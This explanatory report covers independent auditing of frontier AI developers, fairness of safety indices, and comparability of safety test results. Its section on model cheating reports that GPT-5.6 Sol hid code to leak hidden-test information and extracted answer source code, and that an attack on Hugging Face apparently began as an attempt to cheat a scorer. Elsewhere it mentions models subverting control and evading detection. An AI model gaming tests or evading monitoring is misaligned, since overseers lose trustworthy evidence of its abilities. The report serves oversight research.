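In both cases, the developer had a large say in what the assessors looked at. Anthropic chose sabotage as the subject and listed the nine routes to disaster, while OpenAI set the dates for the incident investigation. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria and measures instead of validating the ones a company picked. Under their proposal, auditors could also change the scope when they found something unexpected.

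The proposed audit would cover the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. It would deal with four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. For each, auditors would verify the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

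A tailored assessment requires auditors to have access to the developer's staff, the inner workings of its models, its training processes, and records of who decided what. To protect secrets, the developer could show its most sensitive material to only some of the auditors, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. It could correct factual errors in a draft of the report but should not unduly influence the conclusions. The developer's board would receive the full report even if the public got a redacted one.

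Each finding would also come with the conditions under which it holds, and would no longer apply once those conditions changed. Under this rule, METR's agreement about Opus 4 would not apply to any new model that could reliably manage long, complex tasks.

Brundage and colleagues say that the strictest audits, in which the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, are not yet feasible.

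### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work within a company and can follow a model through its development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that they are needed because outside testers have often seen only the finished model, shortly before release. By then, the company may have long been using it internally. Apollo, which evaluates models for signs of scheming against their developers, points out that testing finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident.

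In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. The two companies have taken different approaches.

Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had also started to give METR employee-like access. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains that Anthropic's employees can talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance,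 and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. By contrast, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, does narrower reviews for Anthropic and needs its approval before publishing.

OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the assessors' own announcements describe the work:

- Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will study whether models try to subvert the company's control over them or their successors.
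- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests of model behaviour, as described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- METR will carry out two assessments, on alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend) and on monitoring. Both focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results.
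- Goodfire will analyse models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, but it will publish its findings too.

OpenAI has also called for safety cases before large training runs. METR's two assessments could provide some of the evidence needed for such a safety case. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly proposes that embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and report publicly on the result. This would amount to testing a safety case from inside the company.

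OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Assessors can also ask to speak to staff whom OpenAI hasn't already approved. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and praised the choice of assessors but concluded, rightly on the published terms, that it did not meet Altman's pledge.

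### Terms, staff and money

Outsiders now know more about these contracts than they did in January 2026, when Brundage and colleagues complained that the terms were rarely visible. Apollo obtained the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI, and METR could describe the main terms of its August investigation, so readers can discount a finding that rests on narrow access even without seeing the contract.

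The developer still has influence despite disclosure. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to hide data merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit what supporting evidence Apollo publishes.

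Assessors also have a reason to go easy on companies that could stop inviting them. METR wrote that, during the OpenAI investigation, it was conscious that it might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its substantive conclusions. Anthropic compares its scheme to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but those examiners don't need the bank's goodwill to return.

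Employees can be wary of talking to assessors too. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report reposted as Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and an assessor who relies on interviews will learn less if staff are afraid.

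Qualified assessors are also very scarce. METR is embedded at Anthropic, has agreed to two assessments at OpenAI and investigated the Hugging Face incident. It has also been looking into similar incidents at Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects such a team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, though he still prefers the arrangement to none. A small team can do useful work if it sticks to one question, as METR did with research speed.

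Large firms could supply more people, but they tend to have other business with the companies they would assess. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial dealings with the developer. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but it accepts free use of the companies' models.

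That free use can be worth a lot. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of OpenAI's credits in its six days there. Its study of research speed at Anthropic took roughly 27 person-weeks, so repeating it at all nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index would take one person almost five years. Somebody independent has to pay for this kind of work, though its defenders can reply that the cost is tiny compared with what frontier developers spend.

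Even with enough money and staff, the findings couldn't be used to rank companies, because they are of different kinds. METR has produced an estimate of research speed for Anthropic and an account of an attack for OpenAI. It does reuse some questions, and the checklist it gave Anthropic in 2025 resembled one it had used with OpenAI for GPT-5, but Anthropic's answers remain private. Ranking companies by the number of problems that embedded assessors had reported would penalise those that let assessors in, since a company that refused would have no reported problems.

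## Do common criteria treat different kinds of developer fairly?

The main argument for tailoring is that the same criterion can mean different things at different companies, so some may lose points for reasons that have little to do with how careful they are. This happens to varying degrees, and the most vocal dispute has been over open weights.

### Open weights

After coming last in the index in July 2026, Mistral told Axios that the index's approach penalises open-source efforts like its own. Mistral's models are open-weight, so "enterprises decide how they're fine-tuned and deployed" and can add the safety controls they need. Mistral also argued that it is risky for a handful of companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone else, and that open models check those companies' power because outsiders can scrutinise the models.

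The Future of Life Institute's other reasons for the grade were that Mistral has no published safety framework, its leaders play down the risks of frontier AI, and its flagship model did badly on safety benchmarks. It also found no public record of Mistral testing that model for dangerous capabilities, letting outsiders test it before release, or running a bug bounty (a scheme that pays people to report flaws). Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told AFP that his staff had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without a response, as NDTV reported.

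Open weights don't explain the poor benchmark results either. On AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses requests that break regulations or company policies, Mistral's model scored 40%. Z.ai and DeepSeek also publish the weights of their frontier models, but those models scored 94% and 78%, and Z.ai's score was the highest of the eight the institute reported. Even if Mistral leaves refusals to its customers on purpose, which may suit a bank that adds its own filters, someone who downloads the model to misuse it won't add any.

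Still, some of the 37 indicators do favour a company that hosts its model. Six stand out:

| Indicator | Why hosting helps | What an open developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting safeguards from fine-tuning | The host can keep its filters on while customers retrain the model | Build safeguards that survive retraining, or hold back its most capable model |
| Watermarking | The host controls how the model generates its output | Mark the output of its own apps |
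| Bug bounties | The host can fix the live model | Pay for reports before release, and fix the next version |
| System prompt transparency | The system prompt, a set of standing instructions, belongs to a hosted product | Publish the prompts for its own apps |
| Risk treatment | It includes monitoring and safeguards after release | Filter the training data and test retrained copies |
| Serious incident reporting | The host can see misuse | Report the incidents it hears about |

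Only the first of these depends almost entirely on hosting. The institute would give credit for tamper-resistant safeguards in an open model, but it found none at Mistral, DeepSeek or Z.ai. Mistral also runs a chat service and sells access to its models, so for customers of those products it could do everything in the table that a host can do.

The other 31 indicators depend little, if at all, on hosting. Any developer can publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers or let outsiders test a model before release.

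Dropping all six indicators would not have changed Mistral's grade. Suppose that it scored zero on each of them and that indicators count equally within a domain (in fact, panellists choose their own weights). The effect would be largest in Safety Frameworks, where removing one of the four indicators would raise the domain score by a third. Mistral's overall score would therefore rise from 0.33 to at most 0.44, which is still an F and below the 0.47 that DeepSeek got with all the indicators included.

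Publishing a model's weights can lower a company's marks on fine-tuning but raise them elsewhere. Under User Privacy, the institute considers whether customers can run a company's best model on their own machines. Under Supporting External Safety Research, it considers whether outside researchers get access to models. The published grades don't show how the panel balanced these effects.

### An older dispute

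In 2023, Meta was in a similar position to Mistral. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues had at least two people score each company on each of the UK government's 42 practices. They gave two points for meeting a practice, one for possibly meeting it and none for failing to meet it. Anthropic got 82% of the available points, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%.

Meta did well on research into risks, and most of the points it lost were on misuse and security. The government's guidance acknowledged that open access to low-risk models could improve safety by allowing more public scrutiny.

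Poor fit might explain why Meta came last, but probably not why it was so far behind the leaders. Meta's 48% was about 40 points out of 84. Leaving out eight practices on which it scored zero would have brought it level with Amazon, but it would have taken fifteen to bring it level with OpenAI. The government's list had nine categories, so the two where Meta did worst probably contained about nine practices between them. Hosting models didn't guarantee good marks. None of the six companies met the practice of preparing for worst-case misuse, including by quickly withdrawing a model, although those that hosted their models could have.

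Meta has since kept the weights of its flagship model, Muse Spark, private. The company rose from sixth to fourth in the July 2026 index, but it still trails Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as it did in 2023. The institute attributed Meta's progress mainly to a more detailed safety framework and more testing.

When Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in 2024, one reader objected that its deployment criteria seemed to penalise companies for releasing weights, which was not clearly harmful at the time. Another reader, who had advised on the project, at first disagreed but changed his mind after checking the criteria. A company could in principle satisfy them with a risk assessment that would make it stop releasing weights at some point, but many of the points went to specific precautions that only a model's host can take. He thought a company with an excellent risk assessment should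 get full credit for releasing a model whose benefits outweighed its risks.

Stein-Perlman accepted that the criteria were flawed. He suggested that a company should get credit either for checking its customers' identities or for showing that it was ready to start once its models became dangerous enough. But this would let companies earn points for saying they will act later. One commenter argued that companies should earn points for security, at least, only when they have demonstrated it.

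### Chinese regulation

American companies often make and publish voluntary safety commitments. Chinese companies make fewer, and the Future of Life Institute thinks this may partly reflect how China regulates AI. Its grading sheets summarise Chinese rules, from binding laws to drafts and policy speeches, which helps reviewers allow for this.

The summaries correct for two mistakes that a reviewer used to American practice might make. One is assuming that a company does nothing about a problem because it has published no policy on it, when the law may already require action. Companies that break China's national rules can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, and can lose their licences. The other is dismissing standards that are officially voluntary. China's main standard for the security of generative AI services isn't binding, but regulators use it to judge whether companies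 have complied with binding rules.

Watermarking shows how this can help a company. China requires labels on AI-generated content, so the institute's grading sheet marks DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud as having watermarks for both text and images. The institute found none at Anthropic or Mistral.

The institute found no binding national rule in China, however, that explicitly addresses the extreme risks of frontier AI. A draft standard from Shanghai lists help with biological weapons and self-replication among dangerous capabilities, but its testing requirement focuses on help with cyberattacks. So if a Chinese company publishes no tests for biological risk, a reviewer can't assume that the law made it run them anyway.

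Even with this context, all three Chinese companies scored below 0.9 and failed Risk Assessment and Existential Safety. Their best domain, or joint best in DeepSeek's case, was Current Harms. This domain includes privacy and watermarking, which Chinese law regulates strictly, so the result is what one would expect if reviewers had taken the law into account. However, the domain also includes benchmark results, on which Alibaba Cloud did surprisingly well.

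The institute wrote that the companies' ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than "independent safety leadership", and reviewers described leaving existential safety to the government as "complete passivity". That criticism is fair for existential safety, because a company that waits for rules that don't exist has no plan, but it would be unfair for watermarking, where following the law achieves the aim.

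The adjustment doesn't remove every advantage. Two of the ten Information Sharing indicators are whether a company has reported to the G7's Hiroshima AI Process and whether it has signed the EU's Code of Practice. A Chinese company that sells mostly at home has less reason to do either. If all ten indicators counted equally, these two would make up about 3% of the overall score. That could easily decide the order of two companies whose scores are 0.01 apart, but it can't explain the gap between Z.ai and OpenAI.

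### Poor practice or poor publication?

A company can score badly because it does little about safety or because it discloses little of what it does. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish between "poor transparency and poor strategy and implementation", since companies control what they disclose. It tried to choose indicators that could still reveal meaningful differences between companies.

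Z.ai told the institute in the survey that it had not commissioned any outside testing before releasing its model. The institute found no public mention of outside testing for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. All four got an F in Risk Assessment, though only Z.ai had confirmed that it commissioned none. If one of the other three had paid for extensive outside testing without disclosing it, the grade would be wrong about its practice.

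A company can also fare worse for being candid. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing its model only after its own staff had used it widely for some time. The institute recommended that OpenAI assess such risks before broad internal use in future. Anthropic and Google DeepMind hadn't specified when their outside tests took place, and neither received that recommendation. A company that saw this might reasonably leave the question blank next time.

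The institute doesn't always hold a company's silence against it. If a company doesn't say whether people can fine-tune or download its frontier model, the institute assumes they can't, which counts in the company's favour. This is sensible, because it would be hard to release a model's weights without anyone noticing, whereas a company can easily skip a safety test in private.

When outsiders can't check a company's safety practices, there is a good case for giving it a low mark if it doesn't disclose them. If raters gave silent companies the benefit of the doubt, a company with bad results would do best by hiding them. But a low mark for silence shouldn't be read as a finding about the company's practices. The company may need to start testing, or it may only need to publish its results.

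### Frontier Model Forum members

The same problem affects the evidence on which kinds of company keep their promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the sixteen companies that had signed eight commitments to the US government in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as testing, security and watermarking. It broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored them using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

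The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, took the top six places. OpenAI led with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and then Amazon and Meta with 66.7% each. The six averaged 74.4%, and the other ten averaged 40.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%, so being a large company is not enough to earn a high score.

One explanation is that Forum members behave better. They build more powerful models, which gives them more reason to take precautions, and the Forum publishes technical reports partly meant to help companies meet voluntary commitments. The other explanation is that the commitments describe what these companies were already doing. The first version applied to models more powerful than the best of the day and gave five examples, all made by companies that are now Forum members. Eight companies signed two months later, including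 Adobe, Salesforce and Palantir, whose businesses are quite different. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories' practices fitted the commitments better.

Some indicators clearly favoured Forum members. Seven companies got a point for belonging to a body that shares information about risks, mostly because they were in the Forum. All ten non-members scored zero on securing model weights, though some of them largely don't develop models. But these indicators account for less than a quarter of the gap between members and non-members.

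Some companies also gained from criteria that did not apply to them. Eight of the sixteen made no audio or image models, yet they got full marks for watermarking audio and images. A company without the relevant product could therefore get full marks on one commitment and zero on another. Leaving such indicators out of that company's total would have been better.

Inflection signed the commitments in the first round but never joined the Forum, and it scored 36.7%, below the average for non-members. One company is weak evidence, but its score suggests that the commitments didn't simply suit the companies that signed first.

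Better practice probably explains a good part of the gap, but a habit of publishing more might too. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish what they had done, so a company could have kept the others in private and scored zero on them. Wang and colleagues released all 480 scores with the reasons for each, so someone could recalculate the gap using only the indicators that apply to every company. That would remove the effect of indicators that don't fit some companies, but it wouldn't correct for companies that did the work without publishing it.

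Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring future commitments to particular companies or parts of the AI supply chain. They also want companies to be required to show publicly how they have met their commitments.

### Telling a misfit criterion from an unwelcome one

A serious weakness in the case for tailoring is that the public bears the risk whatever a company's business model. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the harm to victims is the same whether the attacker downloaded the model or used it through a website.

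The invented company Kestrel hosts its model, while Linnet publishes its model's weights and so can't monitor use, ban accounts or withdraw the model. If a rater excused Linnet from every indicator on these measures for that reason, Linnet might outscore Kestrel. But that inability is part of what makes Linnet's model risky. Linnet also chose its business model, and a rating that excused the consequences would reward companies for giving up control.

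To decide whether a criterion is a misfit for a company, a rater can start with the harm it is meant to prevent. If the company's products can't cause that harm, the criterion is a misfit and should be left out of the company's total. If they can, the company should still get the marks if it provides evidence that it prevents the harm at least as well in some other way. Otherwise, the low score should stand, even if the company dislikes the criterion.

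By this test, a criterion on watermarking images doesn't fit a company whose models produce only text. A Chinese company that labels its output because the law requires it should get the same credit as a company that does so voluntarily. Mistral's lack of a safety framework should count fully against it, because its models can be misused, releasing open weights doesn't prevent it from writing a framework, and it hasn't shown that it has an equivalent.

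Securing model weights is the hardest case. The criterion is meant to keep a dangerous model away from people who would misuse it, so it still applies to Linnet, which has published its weights and so made them available to those people without theft. Linnet would have to show that its model isn't dangerous even after a skilled attacker has removed the safeguards. That may be easy for a weak model, but it becomes harder as models improve, so Linnet could deserve full marks for one release and none for the next.

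## Can safety test results from different developers be compared?

Linnet would need test results to show that its model isn't dangerous, and ratings of hosted models also depend on them. Developers run most of these tests themselves and choose their own set-ups, so two companies' published scores on the same benchmark can come from different tests.

For example, Anthropic has changed its setup for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified several times. The benchmark has 500 programming problems from real software projects. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of them and gave it a command line, a file editor and a planning tool. For Claude 4, it ran all 500 problems, removed the planning tool and switched off the model's written reasoning. For Opus 4.6, it switched reasoning on and averaged 25 trials, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5. For Opus 4.7, it went back to 5 trials and set reasoning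 effort to the maximum.

OpenAI changed its method less, but from o3-mini onwards it used only 477 of the problems. It averaged four trials for o3-mini, while Google averaged ten for Gemini 3 and seems to have run the full set. Even scores from a single company may not be comparable. In the Opus 4.6 system card's table of SWE-bench results, only the figures for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 come from matching set-ups.

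### How the set-up moves a score

Leaving out problems has a limited effect on a model's score. Suppose a model solves 400 of OpenAI's 477 problems, or 83.9%. On all 500, it would score 80.0% if it failed all 23 missing problems and 84.6% if it solved them all. The omission could still reverse the order of two models whose scores are a couple of points apart.

Tools and reasoning can affect test results more. A model with a command line can run its own fix, read the error message and try again, while a model without one has to get the fix right without running it. The size of the effect varies from model to model, so readers can't correct for it by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

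Averaging over 25 trials instead of 5 makes a score steadier without pushing it up or down, but counting a problem as solved if any one of several attempts succeeds raises the score. If a model solves a problem one time in five, its expected score on that problem is 20% with a single attempt (pass@1). With twelve attempts (pass@12), the expected score is 1 − 0.8¹², or about 93%, if the attempts are independent.

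The harness can also change the result, even when two testers think they are running the same benchmark. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* counts more than two dozen harnesses and reports that scores on nominally identical tests can differ by up to 20 percentage points. Researchers at Hugging Face found conflicting scores for the same LLaMA model on a well-known test of general knowledge, and after a long investigation they concluded that the testers had used different harnesses.

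### From coding to dangerous capabilities

OpenAI has since concluded that SWE-bench Verified is no longer a good measure of coding ability, but companies had also used it to assess risk. According to evidence the Future of Life Institute collected in late 2025, Anthropic ran a hard subset of the problems on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an early check on whether the model could automate AI research. OpenAI used the benchmark to assess much the same risk in GPT-5, but ran its set of 477 problems rather than the hard subset.

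The incentives are also worse in safety testing. A company that sells a coding assistant wants a high score, so it has good reason to adjust the set-up until the model does well. On a test of hacking or weapons knowledge, a low score is more convenient, because a high one may oblige the company to add safeguards or delay a release. The company can get a lower score without cheating if it stops looking for a better set-up a little early.

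Differences in the number of attempts are just as large in hacking tests. Many of these are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grading sheets show that OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if GPT-5.5 succeeded in any of twelve attempts. Meta reported Muse Spark's results on Cybench, a set of these challenges, for anywhere from one to thirty attempts, and let the model submit up to 100 guesses at the hidden text. Anthropic ran Opus 4.7 on 35 Cybench challenges, and the sheets describe its scoring in one place as pass@10, the chance of solving a challenge at least once in ten attempts, and in another as pass@1 over ten trials, the average success rate per attempt. If a model solves a challenge one time in five, its pass@10 score would be 89% and its pass@1 score would be 20%.

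A test that one company uses to assess safety may serve another purpose at a different company. Anthropic uses CyberGym, in which models try to reproduce known software vulnerabilities, to help assess hacking risk. Z.ai reported that its GLM-5 model scored 43.2% on CyberGym, but the institute notes that the company wasn't using the test to assess risk.

### What "threshold not reached" means

Each company uses its own safety framework to turn test results into risk levels. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with producing known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with producing novel ones. OpenAI classes a model as High or Critical in each area of risk. Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" and puts an alert threshold below each one as an early warning. The table shows where the companies placed the models that the institute assessed in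 July 2026.

| Company and model | Chemical and biological weapons | Hacking | Automating AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Unsure about CB-1, below CB-2 | No threshold | Not reached |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | High, below Critical | High, below Critical | Below High |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Below alert threshold | Above alert threshold, below critical level | Below alert threshold |
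| Meta, Muse Spark | High before safeguards, moderate or lower after | Moderate | Moderate or lower, as part of "loss of control" |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | No level given | No level given | Not mentioned |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all concluded that their models fell short of the relevant threshold for automating AI research, but for different reasons. Anthropic had seen no sustained doubling in its models' rate of improvement, and it judged that Opus 4.7 wasn't close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 was only modestly better than its predecessor on internal research and engineering tests. Google DeepMind ran five of the seven tasks in the public benchmark RE-Bench, leaving out two that need internet access, and its model's average score fell below the alert threshold.

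A model could pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, if the previous model was already close to doing a researcher's job, a modest improvement might be enough for the new model to do it. A result of "not reached" at OpenAI therefore doesn't imply that Anthropic or Google DeepMind would have come to the same conclusion about the same model.

The companies also handle doubt about biological weapons risks differently. Anthropic couldn't be confident whether Opus 4.7 had passed CB-1, so it applied the stronger protections. Meta rated Muse Spark as high risk before safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model could contribute substantially to an attack. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.1 Pro could give highly accurate and actionable information, but judged it to be below the alert threshold because its instructions for critical stages weren't novel, complete or detailed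 enough.

Of the four companies in the table that assigned risk levels, only Google DeepMind judged its model to be clearly below its first threshold for these weapons. Gemini may have been weaker in biology, or Google DeepMind may have set a higher threshold or required more proof that it had been crossed. The published results don't show which explanation is right.

Thresholds can also concern different attackers. Google DeepMind's threshold is whether a model would significantly help people with low to medium resources. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that tests of dangerous capabilities should measure how a model changes a credible route to harm, and that some people are already closer than others to being able to cause that harm. A model that can explain routine laboratory work might help a student a great deal but add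 little for a trained virologist.

Meta's labels are also easy to misread because its final "moderate or lower" rating for chemical and biological risk describes the risk left after safeguards, whereas OpenAI's High describes what GPT-5.5 can do. Two equally capable models could get those two labels. Anthropic had no formal hacking threshold for Opus 4.7 to reach.

### Getting the most out of a model

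Running every model in the same set-up to make results comparable may understate some models' dangerous capabilities.

Testers call the work of bringing out a model's full abilities "elicitation". They can give the model more time to reason, better tools or further training, or test a "helpful-only" version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. The EU's Code of Practice tells companies to use state-of-the-art methods and to match the elicitation abilities of people who might misuse the model. What works best depends on the model. When Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3.1 Pro's hacking skills, the model did significantly worse with Deep Think, a mode that gives it more computing time to reason, than without it. A tester who used only Deep Think, assuming that more reasoning always helps, would have underestimated the model's skills.

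The largest recent example comes from outside safety testing. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of simple turn-based games whose rules and goals players have to work out for themselves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports that OpenAI's model scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% in one that uses OpenAI's own way of managing context, the information available to a model as it works.

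In the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Switching harnesses made a bigger difference than any change in reasoning effort. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, far above its best score in the standard harness. The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but at maximum effort in both harnesses the gap is still 36 points. The higher score also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

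ARC Prize explains that the two harnesses measure different things. The standard one shows how models differ under equal conditions, so it is right for a ranking. The adapter shows how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it, which is closer to how dangerous the model can be at its best. Someone planning a cyberattack has no reason to use a neutral interface if a better one is available. If Astra's scores had come from a hacking test, a company that relied on the standard harness could have badly underestimated the safeguards it needed.

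But comparing one kind of score with the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely spread comparison, which TNW's own coverage repeated, between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so it should have been compared with Astra's 62.7%. Astra was still far ahead, but the same mistake could have reversed the order of two models with closer scores.

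Testing each model at its best also makes companies harder to rank. A high score may mean the model is dangerous, or that its developer put more work into drawing out its abilities. A rater who marked companies down for high scores would penalise the most thorough testers. ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores for each model, so it won't have to choose between them.

### When a model cheats

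Testers also have to decide what counts as success. METR (2026) faced this decision in June when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Sol often cheated. On one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had evaluated in the same harness.

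METR got three very different estimates:

| How METR treated cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The choice affects Sol's rank as well as its score. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. At over 270 hours, Sol would be well ahead of both. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the highest estimate is far beyond the range in which METR's tasks are reliable.

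METR's usual rule of counting every cheat as a failure makes sense for measuring whether Sol can do long pieces of work honestly. In an assessment of danger, though, the rule misses evidence of hacking skill, because finding a way into hidden files is a kind of hacking. Counting cheats as successes would also be wrong, since breaking into a test doesn't show that the model could have done the task. It would be better to report cheating separately. The attack on Hugging Face a few weeks later, in which Sol took part, seems to have begun as an attempt to cheat an automated scorer.

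METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Two testers could therefore use the same tasks and scoring rule and still get different results.

METR concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and hadn't reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the general trend in AI and on other test results that OpenAI had shared, so the conclusion depended partly on the company's own evidence. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's text before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

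Comparing how often models misbehave is also risky because a low count can come from a well-behaved model, a model that hides its behaviour, or a company that doesn't look very hard. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared cases of misconduct by Sol, because this suggested that the company's monitoring worked. METR would worry more about a later model that showed much less misconduct, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

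### Attempts at common testing

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their in-house safety evaluations on the other's public models, and both published their findings on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's half. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery of users, whistleblowing, self-preservation, help with misuse and the ability to undermine oversight, all in simulated settings and with some safeguards turned off.

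According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), none of the models seemed seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini more readily helped with misuse.

A swap like this stops a company from choosing an easy test for its own model. But the testers may not know how to get the best out of a rival's model, and they have a commercial interest in how it performs. The results also went out of date quickly, because OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 by the time the findings came out (OpenAI, 2025).

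Public safety benchmarks cover more companies. Stanford's HELM project runs two of those used in the institute's index, and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) curates another set, which tests qualities such as resistance to misuse and honesty under pressure. Each benchmark gives every model the same questions, and the results seem fairly repeatable. When IBM Research re-ran models on HELM tasks, most of its scores matched the official ones, and it traced the mismatches to faults in procedure.

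These benchmarks mostly measure how a model responds to prompts, which is useful for comparing products. They are much less informative about what the model could do if someone removed its refusals. Z.ai's model had the highest reported score on AIR-Bench, the HELM benchmark of refusals, yet Z.ai published no details of any tests for biological risk. The institute advises readers to treat benchmark results as a floor, not a comprehensive picture.

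Government testers come closer to a common check on dangerous abilities. The UK AI Security Institute has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It tested both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 for hacking skills before their release. Sharing a tester removes only some of the differences between companies, because each company decides what access to give. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had given some outside testers a version without refusal training or filters, and that the longest continuous access lasted between two and three weeks. The grading sheets give no such period for Anthropic. Companies also often publish their own summaries of what outside testers found.

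A trial with human participants can measure danger more directly than a set of exam questions. Panoplia Laboratories ran a randomised trial, coordinated by the Frontier Model Forum, of how much AI models helped novices with physical laboratory work relevant to a biological threat. A control group had only the internet. But such trials take time, and developers release new models quickly. The models in the trial included Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced. The Future of Life Institute found no such trial for any of the nine flagship models in its July index.

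### Missing details

Differences in set-up would matter less if companies described them fully, since readers could then see which scores to compare, but the descriptions are usually incomplete. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the results, the record lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or the "temperature", which controls how random a model's answers are.

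Where developers and outsiders had reported the same kind of result, the developers' records contained none of these basic details, while the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them. Contributors may have left out some details when they copied results into the database, so the original reports could be a little more complete than these figures suggest.

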